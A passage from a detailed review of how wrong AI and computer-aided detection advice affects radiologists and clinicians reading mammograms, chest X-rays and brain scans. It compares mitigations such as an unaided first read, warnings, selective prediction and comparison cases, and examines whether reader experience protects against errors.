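Other experiments give mixed results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study in radiography, participants generally became less accurate after seeing a heatmap, then more accurate once they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. Seeing a heatmap without a diagnosis seems to have made some of them abandon correct decisions. Susanne Gaube's team at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich tested annotated advice on chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*,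 the annotations significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians, but radiologists improved only slightly. These are average results, and doctors can improve on average while doing worse when the advice is wrong. In a vignette experiment published in *JAMA*, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately biased models.

Heatmaps may therefore help readers find or re-examine a lesion, but there is little evidence that they help readers recognise a wrong judgement about it. Dratsch and colleagues also supplied a heatmap with their wrong categories, and readers still followed many of those categories.

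### Reading first and seeing the advice later

Pesapane and colleagues propose that radiologists read the images unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI's answer, but their results give this little support. The radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of readings when they saw it first, and gave up a correct answer in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading.

The true difference may be even smaller, or reversed. The 36.1% includes errors that the radiologists would have made alone, while the 33.9% counts only readings that they changed from correct to wrong. The 33.9% also seems to be a share of all 180 readings, though only those that were correct at first could be changed in this way. If 86% of the first readings were correct, the radiologists changed 61 of about 155, or 39%. Even if writing down a first impression doesn't prevent these changes, it lets a hospital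 identify them afterwards.

Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, compared the two orders more directly in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). Her readers were students with no background in mammography, who practised on 12 examples before the main task. In the relevant experiment, each of the 20 students judged 1,000 images with prompts visible from the start and 1,000 with prompts that appeared only after a first decision. Half the students began with each method to balance out the effect of practice.

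One image in ten contained a tumour, which Kunar had copied from one of four real cases and pasted onto a healthy mammogram. Of the 100 tumours in each set, 60 had a correct prompt, 20 had a prompt in the wrong place and 20 had none. A quarter of the healthy images had a prompt.

The students missed 21% of the tumours when they decided before seeing the prompts and 29% when the prompts were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. Deciding first helped them find tumours with a misplaced prompt, but it made them miss more tumours with a correct prompt (11% instead of 6%). It made no significant difference for tumours with no prompt. Kunar suggests that people who have already decided an image is normal may dismiss a correct prompt because it contradicts their decision.

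Whether a first look reduces misses overall therefore depends on how good the software is. If the overall percentages count every tumour equally, the students' misses on the 40 tumours without a correct prompt fell from 63.5% to 36%, a gain of 27.5 points. On the other 60 they lost 5 points. The gain and loss cancel out when the share of tumours without a correct prompt (w) satisfies:

27.5 × w = 5 × (1 − w)

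This gives a w of about 15%, or about 26% if the overall percentages weight the three kinds of trial equally. If software correctly marks more than 85% of cancers, these results therefore imply that asking for a first decision would slightly increase the number missed. Early CAD exceeded that level for cancers that screening readers had found, but not for those they had overlooked. The calculation assumes that radiologists would respond as the students did, which is doubtful.

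The scores may also overstate how much misplaced prompts helped the students find tumours. The students pressed a key to report a tumour but did not show where it was. A student who first judged an image with a tumour to be normal, then changed her mind after seeing a prompt on healthy tissue, was marked correct even if she never noticed the tumour. Kunar thinks students probably trusted the prompts to have found something they had missed, since they spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first. She recommends that future experiments ask people to click on the tumour.

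People may also search less carefully on a first look when they know that prompts are coming, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected of CAD users. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people's gaze covered less of the image on this first look than when they had no software. She argues that her own results suggest otherwise, because deciding before seeing the prompts led to fewer misses. But she compared two ways of using prompts and had no unaided condition, so the students could have searched less carefully in both.

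### Advice on request

Another option is to show the advice only when readers ask for it. In another experiment with 20 students (one of whom she excluded from the analysis), Kunar compared automatic prompts with prompts that the students could choose to see after a first decision. The students chose to see them on only 34% of images. With optional prompts, they missed more tumours than with automatic ones (32% against 26%) but gave fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

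The students did not know when they needed help. They asked for prompts on 39.9% of the images with a tumour and 34.5% of those without, not a significant difference. Asking for a prompt also did not make them more sceptical of it. On healthy images with a false prompt, they gave more false alarms when they had asked for the prompt than when it appeared automatically, perhaps because they asked about images that already worried them.

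In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, the suggested category stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked a button, which they did in 84% of cases. Radiologists chose the right category 65% of the time when they looked at the advice and 61% when they didn't. But they often skipped the advice on plainly normal or plainly abnormal images, so this comparison can't show how much the advice helped. The high click rate suggests that a button alone offers little protection against wrong advice, because radiologists will usually press it.

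### Telling readers how reliable the software is

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the Fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection Aids Cancer Detection*, used a simulated mammography task in the laboratory to test whether warnings reduce reliance on wrong prompts from computer-aided detection (CAD). In the first experiment, telling participants beforehand about the drawbacks of CAD had no effect. A more forceful warning did reduce their reliance on wrong prompts, including when tumours were rarer.

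This fits the failure of the videos in the 2023 experiment with radiologists. The videos described the weaknesses of medical AI in general, whereas the successful warning was about the prompts people were about to see and included instructions on what to do about them.

A warning could still do harm if it made readers reject more advice without getting better at recognizing which advice was wrong. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists were wrong in 70% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. They chose the correct category 64% of the time, but would have been right 73% of the time if they had copied every suggestion.

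Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing Transparency of Computer-Aided Detection Impairs Decision-Making in Visual Search*, found that telling people how accurate the software was made them perform worse. They used seven simulated mammography tasks with software of varying accuracy, and told only some participants how accurate it was. Those participants gave more false alarms and were worse at distinguishing tumours from healthy tissue. The researchers suspect that the figures made people trust the software too much.

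Part of the difficulty is that error rates don't directly answer the question a reader faces, which is how likely this woman is to have cancer given what the software found. The answer also depends on how common cancer is:

chance of cancer after a positive result = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If a program flagged 90% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it, a positive result would mean a 7.6% chance of cancer at the English screening rate of 9 cancers per 1,000 women. Someone who hears that the program is "90% accurate" could easily assume a much higher chance.

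In *How Well Do Practicing Radiologists Interpret the Results of CAD Technology?* (2022), Branch, Williams and colleagues asked 28 practising radiologists to estimate the probability that a woman had cancer without seeing her mammogram. They gave the radiologists the software's verdict on the mammogram, the software's true-positive and false-positive rates, and the prevalence of cancer. The radiologists overestimated the probability whether the verdict was positive or negative, and so did a comparison group of people outside the profession. Neglect of the low prevalence did not fully explain the errors.

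The participants had no image to examine, so the experiment tested reasoning about numbers, not mammogram reading. The result still counts against Dratsch's suggestion that software should display a probability for each category, unless the display gives the chance of cancer in the population that the radiologist sees. It would be better for the software to do this calculation than to leave it to the radiologist.

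### Withholding doubtful advice

If readers struggle to judge the advice, the software could give them less of it. In selective prediction, a program estimates how likely its answer is to be correct for each case and shows no answer when that likelihood falls below a chosen level. Baltzer's proposal for AI that stays in the background relies on the same idea.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, asked clinicians to diagnose hospital patients and tested the effect of selective prediction, in which the program withholds some of its advice. They also measured how clinicians performed on the same kind of case without AI, which many mammography experiments do not do. On cases the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right 66% of the time alone, 56% with its advice, and 64% when the program withheld the advice. Selective prediction therefore removed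 most of the harm to overall accuracy.

Withholding the AI's answer also changed the kinds of mistake clinicians made. They missed more diagnoses when they knew an answer had been withheld than when there was no AI at all. They may have taken the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as some CAD users took a missing prompt as reassurance. This would be a serious fault in screening, since the cases a program cannot classify confidently are likely to include many of the hard cancers. A message such as "no assessment: read as if without software" might prevent the misunderstanding, but that needs testing.

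The method also depends on how well the software's confidence predicts its errors. If the program misses a cancer with high confidence, it will still display the wrong answer. When it withholds a correct answer, the reader loses some help.

Developers are building systems of this kind for mammography. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a program that indicates how reliable its own interpretation is. The program had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) of 94.6%. At the cancer rate in English screening, a program that called every woman healthy would have a negative predictive value of 99.1%, so the cases must have included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Neither of the reported figures shows whether radiologists make fewer errors when the program marks an interpretation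 as unreliable.

### Known cases for comparison

Another approach gives readers images to check the advice against. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested this on chest X-rays in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. The display shows other X-rays with the same diagnosis the AI gave, instead of explaining how the AI reached it. The clinician compares them with the patient's image and decides whether they match.

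Wrong suggestions did little harm with this display. Clinicians using it compare images, which they are trained to do, whereas with a heatmap they have to work out what a network was responding to. Comparison may be harder in mammography, where a cancer can be a faint distortion that looks different in every breast, and nobody has shown that the result holds there. Screening readers would also have less time to compare images, since they often spend only about half a minute on a case.

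### Which remedies have the best support

Selective advice has the strongest evidence, because the experiment measured the harm against unaided performance and found that withholding the advice removed most of the harm. The participants were clinicians, but they were not reading mammograms. Missed diagnoses also increased, so screening programmes should test selective advice on radiologists before adopting it. Showing known cases for comparison has the next strongest evidence. It also worked with clinicians, but only in a single experiment, which did not use mammograms.

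The evidence for a first unaided look comes from a well-balanced experiment with students. The unaided look helped when prompts were misplaced, did not help when they were missing, and made correct prompts less useful. The radiologists in Milan gave up correct answers about as often as they followed advice shown first. Regardless of these results, an unaided look has the practical advantage of leaving a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the advice.

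Heatmaps rank lower even though they had the best results with breast radiologists. The fixed order in the Milan study could explain much of the improvement, and the larger randomised experiment found none. Strong, specific warnings have worked only in laboratory tasks, and general warnings did not help radiologists. Publishing accuracy figures ranks last because the direct test found that it made performance worse.

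Training is not included in this ranking because none of these experiments tested it, although Kunar recommends it, as do Pesapane and colleagues. Pesapane's team suggests teaching with cases on which radiologists and AI disagreed, which would at least give trainees practice in deciding which suggestions to reject.

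## Comparisons of readers by experience and skill

In several experiments, wrong advice hurt beginners more than senior readers, but a re-analysis of the UK CAD trial suggests that the best readers lost the most. The studies are hard to compare partly because "experience" can mean at least four things.

Years in practice are the easiest measure of experience. Dratsch and colleagues compared groups that differed in years of work, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues divided residents by year of training, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted only years spent on breast imaging.

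Readers with the same number of years of experience can differ greatly in how many mammograms they read. More than half of the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment read fewer than ten a week. Even at ten a week, a radiologist would need about eight years to read the 4,000 examinations that an English screening reader must read every year.

Pesapane, writing in AuntMinnieEurope, describes a July 2026 study of mammogram reading in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. This is an average benefit, so it doesn't show which group copes better when the software is wrong.

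Measured skill is how well a reader distinguishes cancers from healthy breasts on cases with known answers. It is the most direct of the four measures, but researchers must estimate it from a limited number of readings, which causes a problem in the best-known comparison by skill.

### Strong and weak readers in the UK trial

Taylor's team found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-analysed the trial's data and disagreed. They used three quantities:

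difficulty of a cancer (d) = share of readers who missed it without CAD

discriminating ability of a reader (s) = sensitivity + specificity − 1, without CAD

impact of CAD = probability of recall with CAD − probability of recall without CAD

Without CAD, all 50 readers recalled the same 18 of the 60 cancers, so those cancers had a difficulty of 0. The average difficulty was 0.24. A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 25% of healthy women has a discriminating ability of 0.80 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.55. Recalling everyone or recalling women at random gives a score of 0, so a reader can't raise the score just by recalling more women. The trial's readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

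Each reader judged each cancer only once with CAD and once without it, which is too little to estimate a probability for each pairing. The researchers therefore assumed that the chance of recall changes smoothly with the cancer's difficulty and the reader's ability. They fitted one logistic regression to the readings with CAD and another to those without. Each model started with only a constant, and an automated procedure added terms for difficulty, ability and their combinations only when the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for complexity. The impact of CAD is the difference between the chances of recall estimated by the two models. For example, for a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.28, the estimated chance of recall rose from 66% to 75% with CAD. For an ability of 0.76 and a difficulty of 0.50, it fell from 74% to 51%.

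The researchers plotted these estimates and used the plot to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. They then compared the actual recalls in two of the resulting groups.

| Readers and cancers | Recalled without CAD | Change in sensitivity with CAD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, 45 easy cancers | 1,776 of 1,977 (89.8%) | +0.016 | +0.003 to +0.028 |
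| 6 strongest readers, 15 hard cancers | 36 of 89 (40.4%) | −0.145 | −0.257 to −0.034 |

The weaker readers made about 32 more correct recalls of easy cancers in total, less than one per reader. The strongest readers made about 13 fewer correct recalls of hard cancers, roughly two per reader. The paper's abstract calls all 50 readers radiologists, but 20 were radiographers or breast clinicians.

Over all 60 cancers, the trial's readers made about 15 more correct recalls with CAD than without it. The two groups in the table had a net gain of 19 (32 − 13), so the other readings must have produced a net loss of only about four. These include 659 readings of hard cancers by the weaker readers, who therefore probably lost little. Either skill made readers much more vulnerable to CAD on hard cancers, or the way the researchers formed the groups exaggerated the strongest readers' loss.

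### Cut-offs chosen after the fact

Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and the cut-off of 0.65 as "ad hoc". They chose it because it separated the readers whom CAD seemed to help from those it seemed to hurt. Choosing a cut-off this way makes a difference between the groups likely even if the true pattern is weaker, and the confidence interval doesn't account for how the cut-off was chosen.

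The choice of cut-off also matters because many readers scored close to it. Four of the six strongest readers scored between 0.65 and 0.70, and ten others scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The strong group would have had 16 readers with a cut-off of 0.60 and two with a cut-off of 0.70.

The fitted models have a similar weakness at the extremes of ability, where there are few readers. The greatest estimated harm over all cancers is at an ability of 0.758, which only the best reader reached. Only one reader scored below 0.45. For cancers found by screening, the model's largest estimated gain from CAD (29 points) and largest estimated loss (30 points) are both for this reader, depending on the difficulty of the cancer. The researchers found the same pattern with other regression methods, but those methods used the same readings.

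The link to wrong advice is also indirect. In the researchers' breakdown by difficulty, the software had correctly marked only four of the 15 hard cancers, so missing or misplaced prompts are an obvious possible cause of the strongest readers' loss. But when the researchers divided the cancers by whether the prompts were correct, that loss was not significant in either group. Wrong prompts also can't explain the largest loss the models estimated, 43 points, because it was for the best reader on cancers that the software had marked correctly.

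### Were the strongest readers partly lucky?

A high test score usually reflects some luck as well as skill. The luck is unlikely to repeat, so people chosen for high scores tend to do worse on a second test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular concern here because the same unaided readings determined who counted as a strong reader and served as the baseline for measuring the effect of CAD. Part of the loss among the strongest readers could have occurred even if they had read the cases again without CAD.

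Povyakalo and colleagues reply that readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). If the two are unrelated, choosing readers by ability would not select those who had detected more cancers by chance.

This reply is weak. A p-value of 0.08 among 50 readers doesn't show that there is no correlation, and some correlation is likely because sensitivity is part of the ability score. The strongest readers also recalled more of the hard cancers without CAD, 40.4% against 29.3% for the others. The researchers considered this difference not significant, apparently because the confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. A direct test that treats the decisions as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04.

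The published counts give a rough upper limit on the effect of luck. Without CAD, all 50 readers recalled 30.6% of the hard cancers, about 10 points less than the strongest six. If that lead was entirely luck, the six would have lost about 10 points on a second reading without any software. Only about 5 of the 14.5 points would then be due to CAD, well within the margin of error. Some of the lead was surely skill, so luck probably accounts for less than 10 points, but the analysis can't show how much less.

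Regression to the mean among the cancers would have made the researchers' result look weaker. They classified cancers as hard because many readers missed them, so those cancers should have looked slightly easier on a second reading. But this bias is small, because each cancer's difficulty is averaged over 50 readers and chance has little influence on it.

The loss of 0.145 is therefore a reason to study strong readers more closely, but it doesn't establish that CAD makes skilled readers perform worse. The researchers also analysed only women with cancer. They don't report whether the strongest readers recalled fewer healthy women when using CAD. If they did, part of the loss could come from greater caution about recalling women in general.

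### A larger test with chest X-rays

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied the same question with 140 radiologists and a method that deals with regression to the mean. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI that gave the probability of each of 15 findings. Of the radiologists, 107 saw different patients in the two conditions and 33 saw the same patients in both. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, which avoids the practice effects that complicate several of the mammography experiments.

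Radiologists also answered with a probability from 0 to 100, and the average of five chest specialists' answers was treated as the correct answer. If the specialists' average was 95 and a radiologist answered 80, the radiologist's error was 15. The benefit of AI is the radiologist's error without AI minus the error with AI.

The benefit of AI assistance varied between radiologists, from about −1.3 to +1.4 points, compared with unaided errors of about 6 to 14. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit. The researchers used a model combining all three to divide 136 radiologists into those likely to benefit more and those likely to benefit less. The average benefit was 0.07 points in the group likely to benefit more and 0.09 in the other. Dividing the same radiologists by their actual results gave averages of +0.47 and −0.36.

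Measured skill was a poor predictor too. When the researchers used the same readings to measure both skill and benefit, they found a strong but false link, in which radiologists with larger unaided errors seemed to gain more from AI. The algebra shows where it comes from. Let u and a be a radiologist's true error without and with AI, and let e be the luck in the measured unaided error. The slope of benefit against unaided error then comes out as:

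(Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)) / (Var(u) + Var(e))

Cov measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and Var measures how much one quantity varies. Even if true benefit is unrelated to true skill, so that the first term is zero, the Var(e) in the numerator makes the slope positive. Yu and colleagues removed this term by measuring skill on some patients and benefit on others, and the link between skill and benefit was then no longer statistically significant. A similar check of the UK trial could use half of the cases to identify the strongest readers and the other half to measure the effect of CAD on them.

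The chest study's comparisons by experience average over right and wrong advice, so they don't show that experience is useless against wrong advice. Suppose that AI is right in 90% of cases. A beginner who improves by 4 points when it is right and gets worse by 30 when it is wrong gains 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 30 = 0.6 points on average. A senior who improves by 2 points and gets worse by 12 also gains 0.6 on average, although wrong advice harms the senior much less.

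The margins of error also do not rule out a modest effect of experience. Each group average from the combined model has a confidence interval of about 0.3 points either side, which is large compared with the 0.8-point gap between the radiologists who benefited more and those who benefited less.

The size of the AI's error did predict the effect. Radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI was within 20 points of the truth, and rose by about 17 points when it was more than 80 points off, though this happened in only 371 readings. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of AI error from the effect of the case itself.

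### Residents who reconsidered their own readings

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), the newest mammography study of beginners, recorded how often they changed their minds after seeing AI output. Ten radiology residents with three to 12 months of breast imaging experience judged 223 breasts, giving each a BI-RADS category and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the images again, together with their own earlier answers and the output of a commercial program, BreastView. The program rated each breast as having no findings or findings of low, medium or high suspicion.

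Residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 moved closer to the category that two breast specialists had agreed on and 80 moved further away. Exact agreement with the specialists rose only slightly, from 46.6% to 47.6%. However, residents put 82.3% of the breasts that the specialists considered suspicious in category 4 or 5, up from 72.0%, without over-calling more of the others.

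Residents usually changed their category in the direction of the software's result. When it reported high suspicion, they raised the category 63 times and lowered it three times. When it reported no findings, they lowered it 67 times and raised it 12 times. The 80 changes away from the specialists' answer do not measure harm from wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant errors and had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. The specialists' opinion also does not prove whether a woman had cancer.

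Confidence changed more often than the category, rising in 372 readings and falling in 57. In 325 readings only the confidence changed, and residents explained 271 of these changes by choosing "trust in AI over initial judgment" from three possible reasons. That reason is odd when the category stayed the same, and many of them probably meant that the software agreed with them. Such agreement is reassuring whether the shared answer is right or wrong, and counting only changed categories would miss this effect.

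The study was meant to compare the five residents with up to six months of breast imaging experience with the five who had more, but the paper gives no results for the two groups. Individual residents with similar training did differ greatly. One changed 11 of 223 categories and another changed 31, and the spread among the ten is wider than chance alone would normally produce. Some residents mostly raised categories, while others mostly lowered them.

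Doubt about the particular case was a better predictor of whether readers changed their assessment. Residents changed the category in 27.0% of readings they had rated 2 for confidence, but in only 3.6% of those they had rated 5. The Swedish breast radiologists also changed their minds mainly on doubtful cases. If doubt makes readers open to the software's opinion, experience may protect them mainly by reducing the number of cases they doubt, and may protect them much less on the cases that remain doubtful.

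### The mammography experiments side by side

The table covers the experiments that used mammograms or written mammography and ultrasound reports. For experiments with three groups, it gives results for the lowest and highest groups.

| Experiment | Measure of experience | Readers per group, from least to most experienced | Outcome | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
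| Dratsch and colleagues | Years of work | 11, 11, 5 | Correct category with wrong advice | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues (written reports) | Year of residency | 10, 10 | Correct management, misleading estimate compared with agreeing one | 32 points lower | 1 point lower |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Low, medium or high experience as breast radiologists | 2, 2, 2 | Followed wrong category shown first, without heatmap | 41.7% | 30.0% |
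| Povyakalo and colleagues | Measured skill | 44, 6 | Change in sensitivity with CAD, whether right or wrong | 1.6 points higher on easy cancers | 14.5 points lower on hard cancers |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Years in breast imaging | 3 in all | Positive readings changed to negative with AI, whether right or wrong | Unclear: 41% or 21% | Unclear: 21% or 41% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Previous experience of AI | 92 in all | Average error, in BI-RADS categories | 0.05 | 0.06 |
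| Taib and colleagues | Years; median 14, middle half 7 to 25 | 10, not divided | Median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed | 32 points lower for the whole group | No separate result |
| Cîrlig and colleagues | Months of breast imaging | 5, 5 | Changed category after seeing AI output | No separate result | No separate result |

The Swedish results are unclear because the paper is inconsistent about which radiologists were more experienced. One radiologist did all the second readings and changed 41% of her positive decisions to negative. The two who shared the first readings changed 21% of theirs. According to the description of the methods, the second reader had more than five years of experience in breast imaging and the other two had more than ten, but in a note under the results, the second reader is described as the more experienced. The numbers could therefore count for or against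 experience, and with only three radiologists they would be weak evidence either way.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also misreport the comparison by experience in the 2023 experiment with planted categories. They write that its readers wrongly followed the AI in 20 to 45% of cases, but those are the percentages of cases that readers got right. Anyone relying on their summary would think that the most experienced radiologists made the most errors.

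In the Milan experiment, which AuntMinnieEurope reported, the error rates of 41.7% and 30.0% correspond to 25 and 18 errors in 60 readings. Even if all these readings were independent, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. We can also learn almost nothing about the effect of experience from the averages in Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

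### Why the comparisons disagree

Whether beginners or experts look more vulnerable to wrong advice can depend on which outcome researchers measure. If two readers working alone would be right on 90% and 30% of a set of cases, and each gives in to wrong advice in a third of them, their accuracy falls to 60% and 20%. The weaker reader looks more vulnerable when researchers compare final accuracy, but the stronger one does when they compare the loss, which is 30 points for the stronger reader and 10 for the weaker.

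The studies measured the effect of wrong advice differently, which explains part of the conflict in the table. The 2023 experiment counted correct answers, which favours strong readers. The Milan study counted agreement with wrong suggestions. This also favours strong readers, because weaker readers make some of the same mistakes unaided. Povyakalo and colleagues measured the fall from unaided reading. This counts against strong readers, who had further to fall because they started 11 points above the others on the hard cancers.

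Case difficulty also matters. The advanced residents could check each risk estimate against a written description of the findings. In the UK re-analysis, however, at least half of the readers missed each cancer, and the six strongest readers missed most of them. On such cases, even a very good reader has little firm evidence of her own for rejecting the software's advice.

The direction of the error also differs. The UK re-analysis covers only missed cancers, whereas the finding that inexperienced radiologists leaned most towards the suggested category concerns suggestions that were too high. A senior reader might easily dismiss false alarms but still accept false reassurance, as the ten experienced screening readers in the British experiment did.

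Yu and colleagues found the opposite with chest X-rays. Radiologists did worse when the AI's probability was 20 or more points too high, but on average still did better than alone when it was up to 60 points too low. Most of the findings were rare, and a probability that is too low can still prompt a useful correction, unlike a missing mark on a tumour. Because the two results concern different kinds of advice, neither shows which errors are more dangerous in general. None of these studies included enough senior readers to tell whether experience protects better against one kind of error than the other.

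The two experiments that compared radiologists of different experience on mammograms with planted wrong categories had only seven people in their most experienced groups combined, so two or three unusually trusting or sceptical people could change the result substantially. The advanced residents were a larger group, but they were still in training.

### Partial protection

In the table, more experienced readers usually give more correct answers when the advice is wrong, but much of this advantage probably comes from being better at reading mammograms. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that the radiologists who were best at reading chest X-rays without AI generally remained the best with it. The evidence that experienced readers also give less weight to wrong advice is weaker. It comes mainly from inexperienced radiologists' stronger tendency to choose categories that were too high, and from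 the residents who judged written reports.

The table does not show that experience makes readers immune to wrong advice. Sánchez concludes from the 2023 experiment that experience reduced the effect of wrong advice without removing it. The British screening readers, half of whom had between seven and 25 years of experience, found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. Only the advanced residents' results suggest near-immunity, and those residents saw no images.

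A hospital therefore can't assume that a senior radiologist will catch the software's mistakes, or that all beginners will respond to it in the same way. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response directly, on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients. For missed cancers this would take a large test. If a reader's decisions with and without the software differ on 30% of the cancers it misses, estimating her net loss to within 10 percentage points requires about this many of them:

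1.96² × 0.30 / 0.10² ≈ 115

If the software missed one cancer in ten, an English screening reader who read only the required minimum number of mammograms would need about 30 years to see 115 of these missed cancers in ordinary work. The hospital would therefore have to collect the cases from its archives or share a test set with other hospitals.

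## Wrong machine advice in other clinical settings

Researchers have run similar experiments with chest X-rays, brain scans, tissue slides and written case histories. Some of these experiments recorded what the same doctors decided without the advice, which most of the mammography experiments with planted errors did not.

### Chest X-rays and the source of the advice

In 2021 Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice on chest X-rays, some of it wrong. People wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. Sánchez takes this as a sign that over-reliance comes from how clinicians use advice when they are uncertain, and is not specific to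 machines.

The second readers in England who seemed to copy their colleagues' recalls fit this view. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in a follow-up by Gaube's team with 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians, the label also made little difference to how highly participants rated the advice. Teaching radiologists to distrust machines would therefore address only part of the problem. But software can do more damage than a mistaken colleague, because every hospital that uses it gets the same mistakes.

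Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured the harm of wrong AI results by comparing radiologists' readings with and without them. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session, but in the other three they saw results that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made these results wrong in 12 cases, with four missed cancers and eight false alarms.

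On the four cancers, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI to 33.0% with it. On the eight false alarms, the share of patients they wrongly sent for a scan rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. Both rates were somewhat lower when the program outlined the suspicious area (20.7% and 80.5%) or when the radiologists believed nobody would keep the AI's result on file (26.7% and 80.5%).

Four cancers and six readers give only 24 readings per session, so the miss rates are rough, and the unaided session always came first. Greater caution may explain part of the harm in several of the mammography studies, but it can't explain this result, because the radiologists also raised more false alarms. The computer's false alarms could also do more harm here than in the British mammography experiment, where readers already recalled 79% of the wrongly flagged women without help.

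### False alarms on brain scans

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms on 20 brain scans with and without commercial software. The software had raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans and made no mistakes on the other ten.

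In each of two sessions, at least four weeks apart, the radiologists read half of the scans with the software and half without it. Practice therefore can't explain the results as easily as it can in the British and Swedish mammography experiments. The radiologists first saw five examples on which the software was right, and the researchers told them to look at its marks before looking at the original images.

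| Readers (three per group) | False finding rated "certainly not present", unaided | The same, with AI | Follow-up MRI advised for false finding, unaided | The same, with AI | Real aneurysms found, unaided | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
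| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

Inexperienced readers, residents with up to a year of neuroradiology, rated 63.3% of the false findings as certainly harmless without the software and 23.3% with it. For the very experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, this percentage was the same with and without the software. The residents' ratings and follow-up advice both changed significantly, but neither changed significantly in the other two groups.

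The residents also gained the most from the software. If each of the 12 aneurysms in the set is counted once per reader, the three residents together found about 11 more with the software and requested 12 more MRI scans because of its false alarms. Whether the extra detections justify the extra scans depends on how common aneurysms are. About 2% of people have one, so in practice the software would give many more false alarms per real aneurysm than it did in this set.

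The neuroradiologists probably resisted the wrong marks because they could check them. The software had mistaken looping vessels, funnel-shaped branch points and small side branches for aneurysms. A specialist can identify these by following the artery through the scan or rotating a three-dimensional view of it. A faint asymmetry on a mammogram often has no structure to follow, which may be why very experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment still followed wrong categories. But three people per group are too few to show that neuroradiologists are immune to wrong advice.

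Two of the nine radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. These follow-ups would look like automation bias in a count of decisions, but training radiologists to judge the advice better would not prevent them.

The experiment did not include any planted cases in which the software missed an aneurysm. Many readers assumed the makers had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might overlook. The British screening readers lost the most accuracy on cancers their software had overlooked.

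### Students and qualified radiographers

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared 54 radiography students with 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant judged three of 21 examinations of hands and arms before and after seeing an AI's output. The AI had done well in laboratory tests, but it was right on only 12 of the 21. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Otherwise its output generally improved accuracy, except among students judging X-rays that showed an abnormality.

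The direction matches the mammography experiments, although the falls are much smaller than the gaps of 37 to 60 points that Dratsch and colleagues found. Those gaps included the benefit of correct advice, whereas these falls are measured from each participant's own first answer. The participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's diagnosis, and their trust in the program declined during the study. The program was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, which may have made its advice easier to resist than that of a more accurate program.

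### Overturned judgements in pathology

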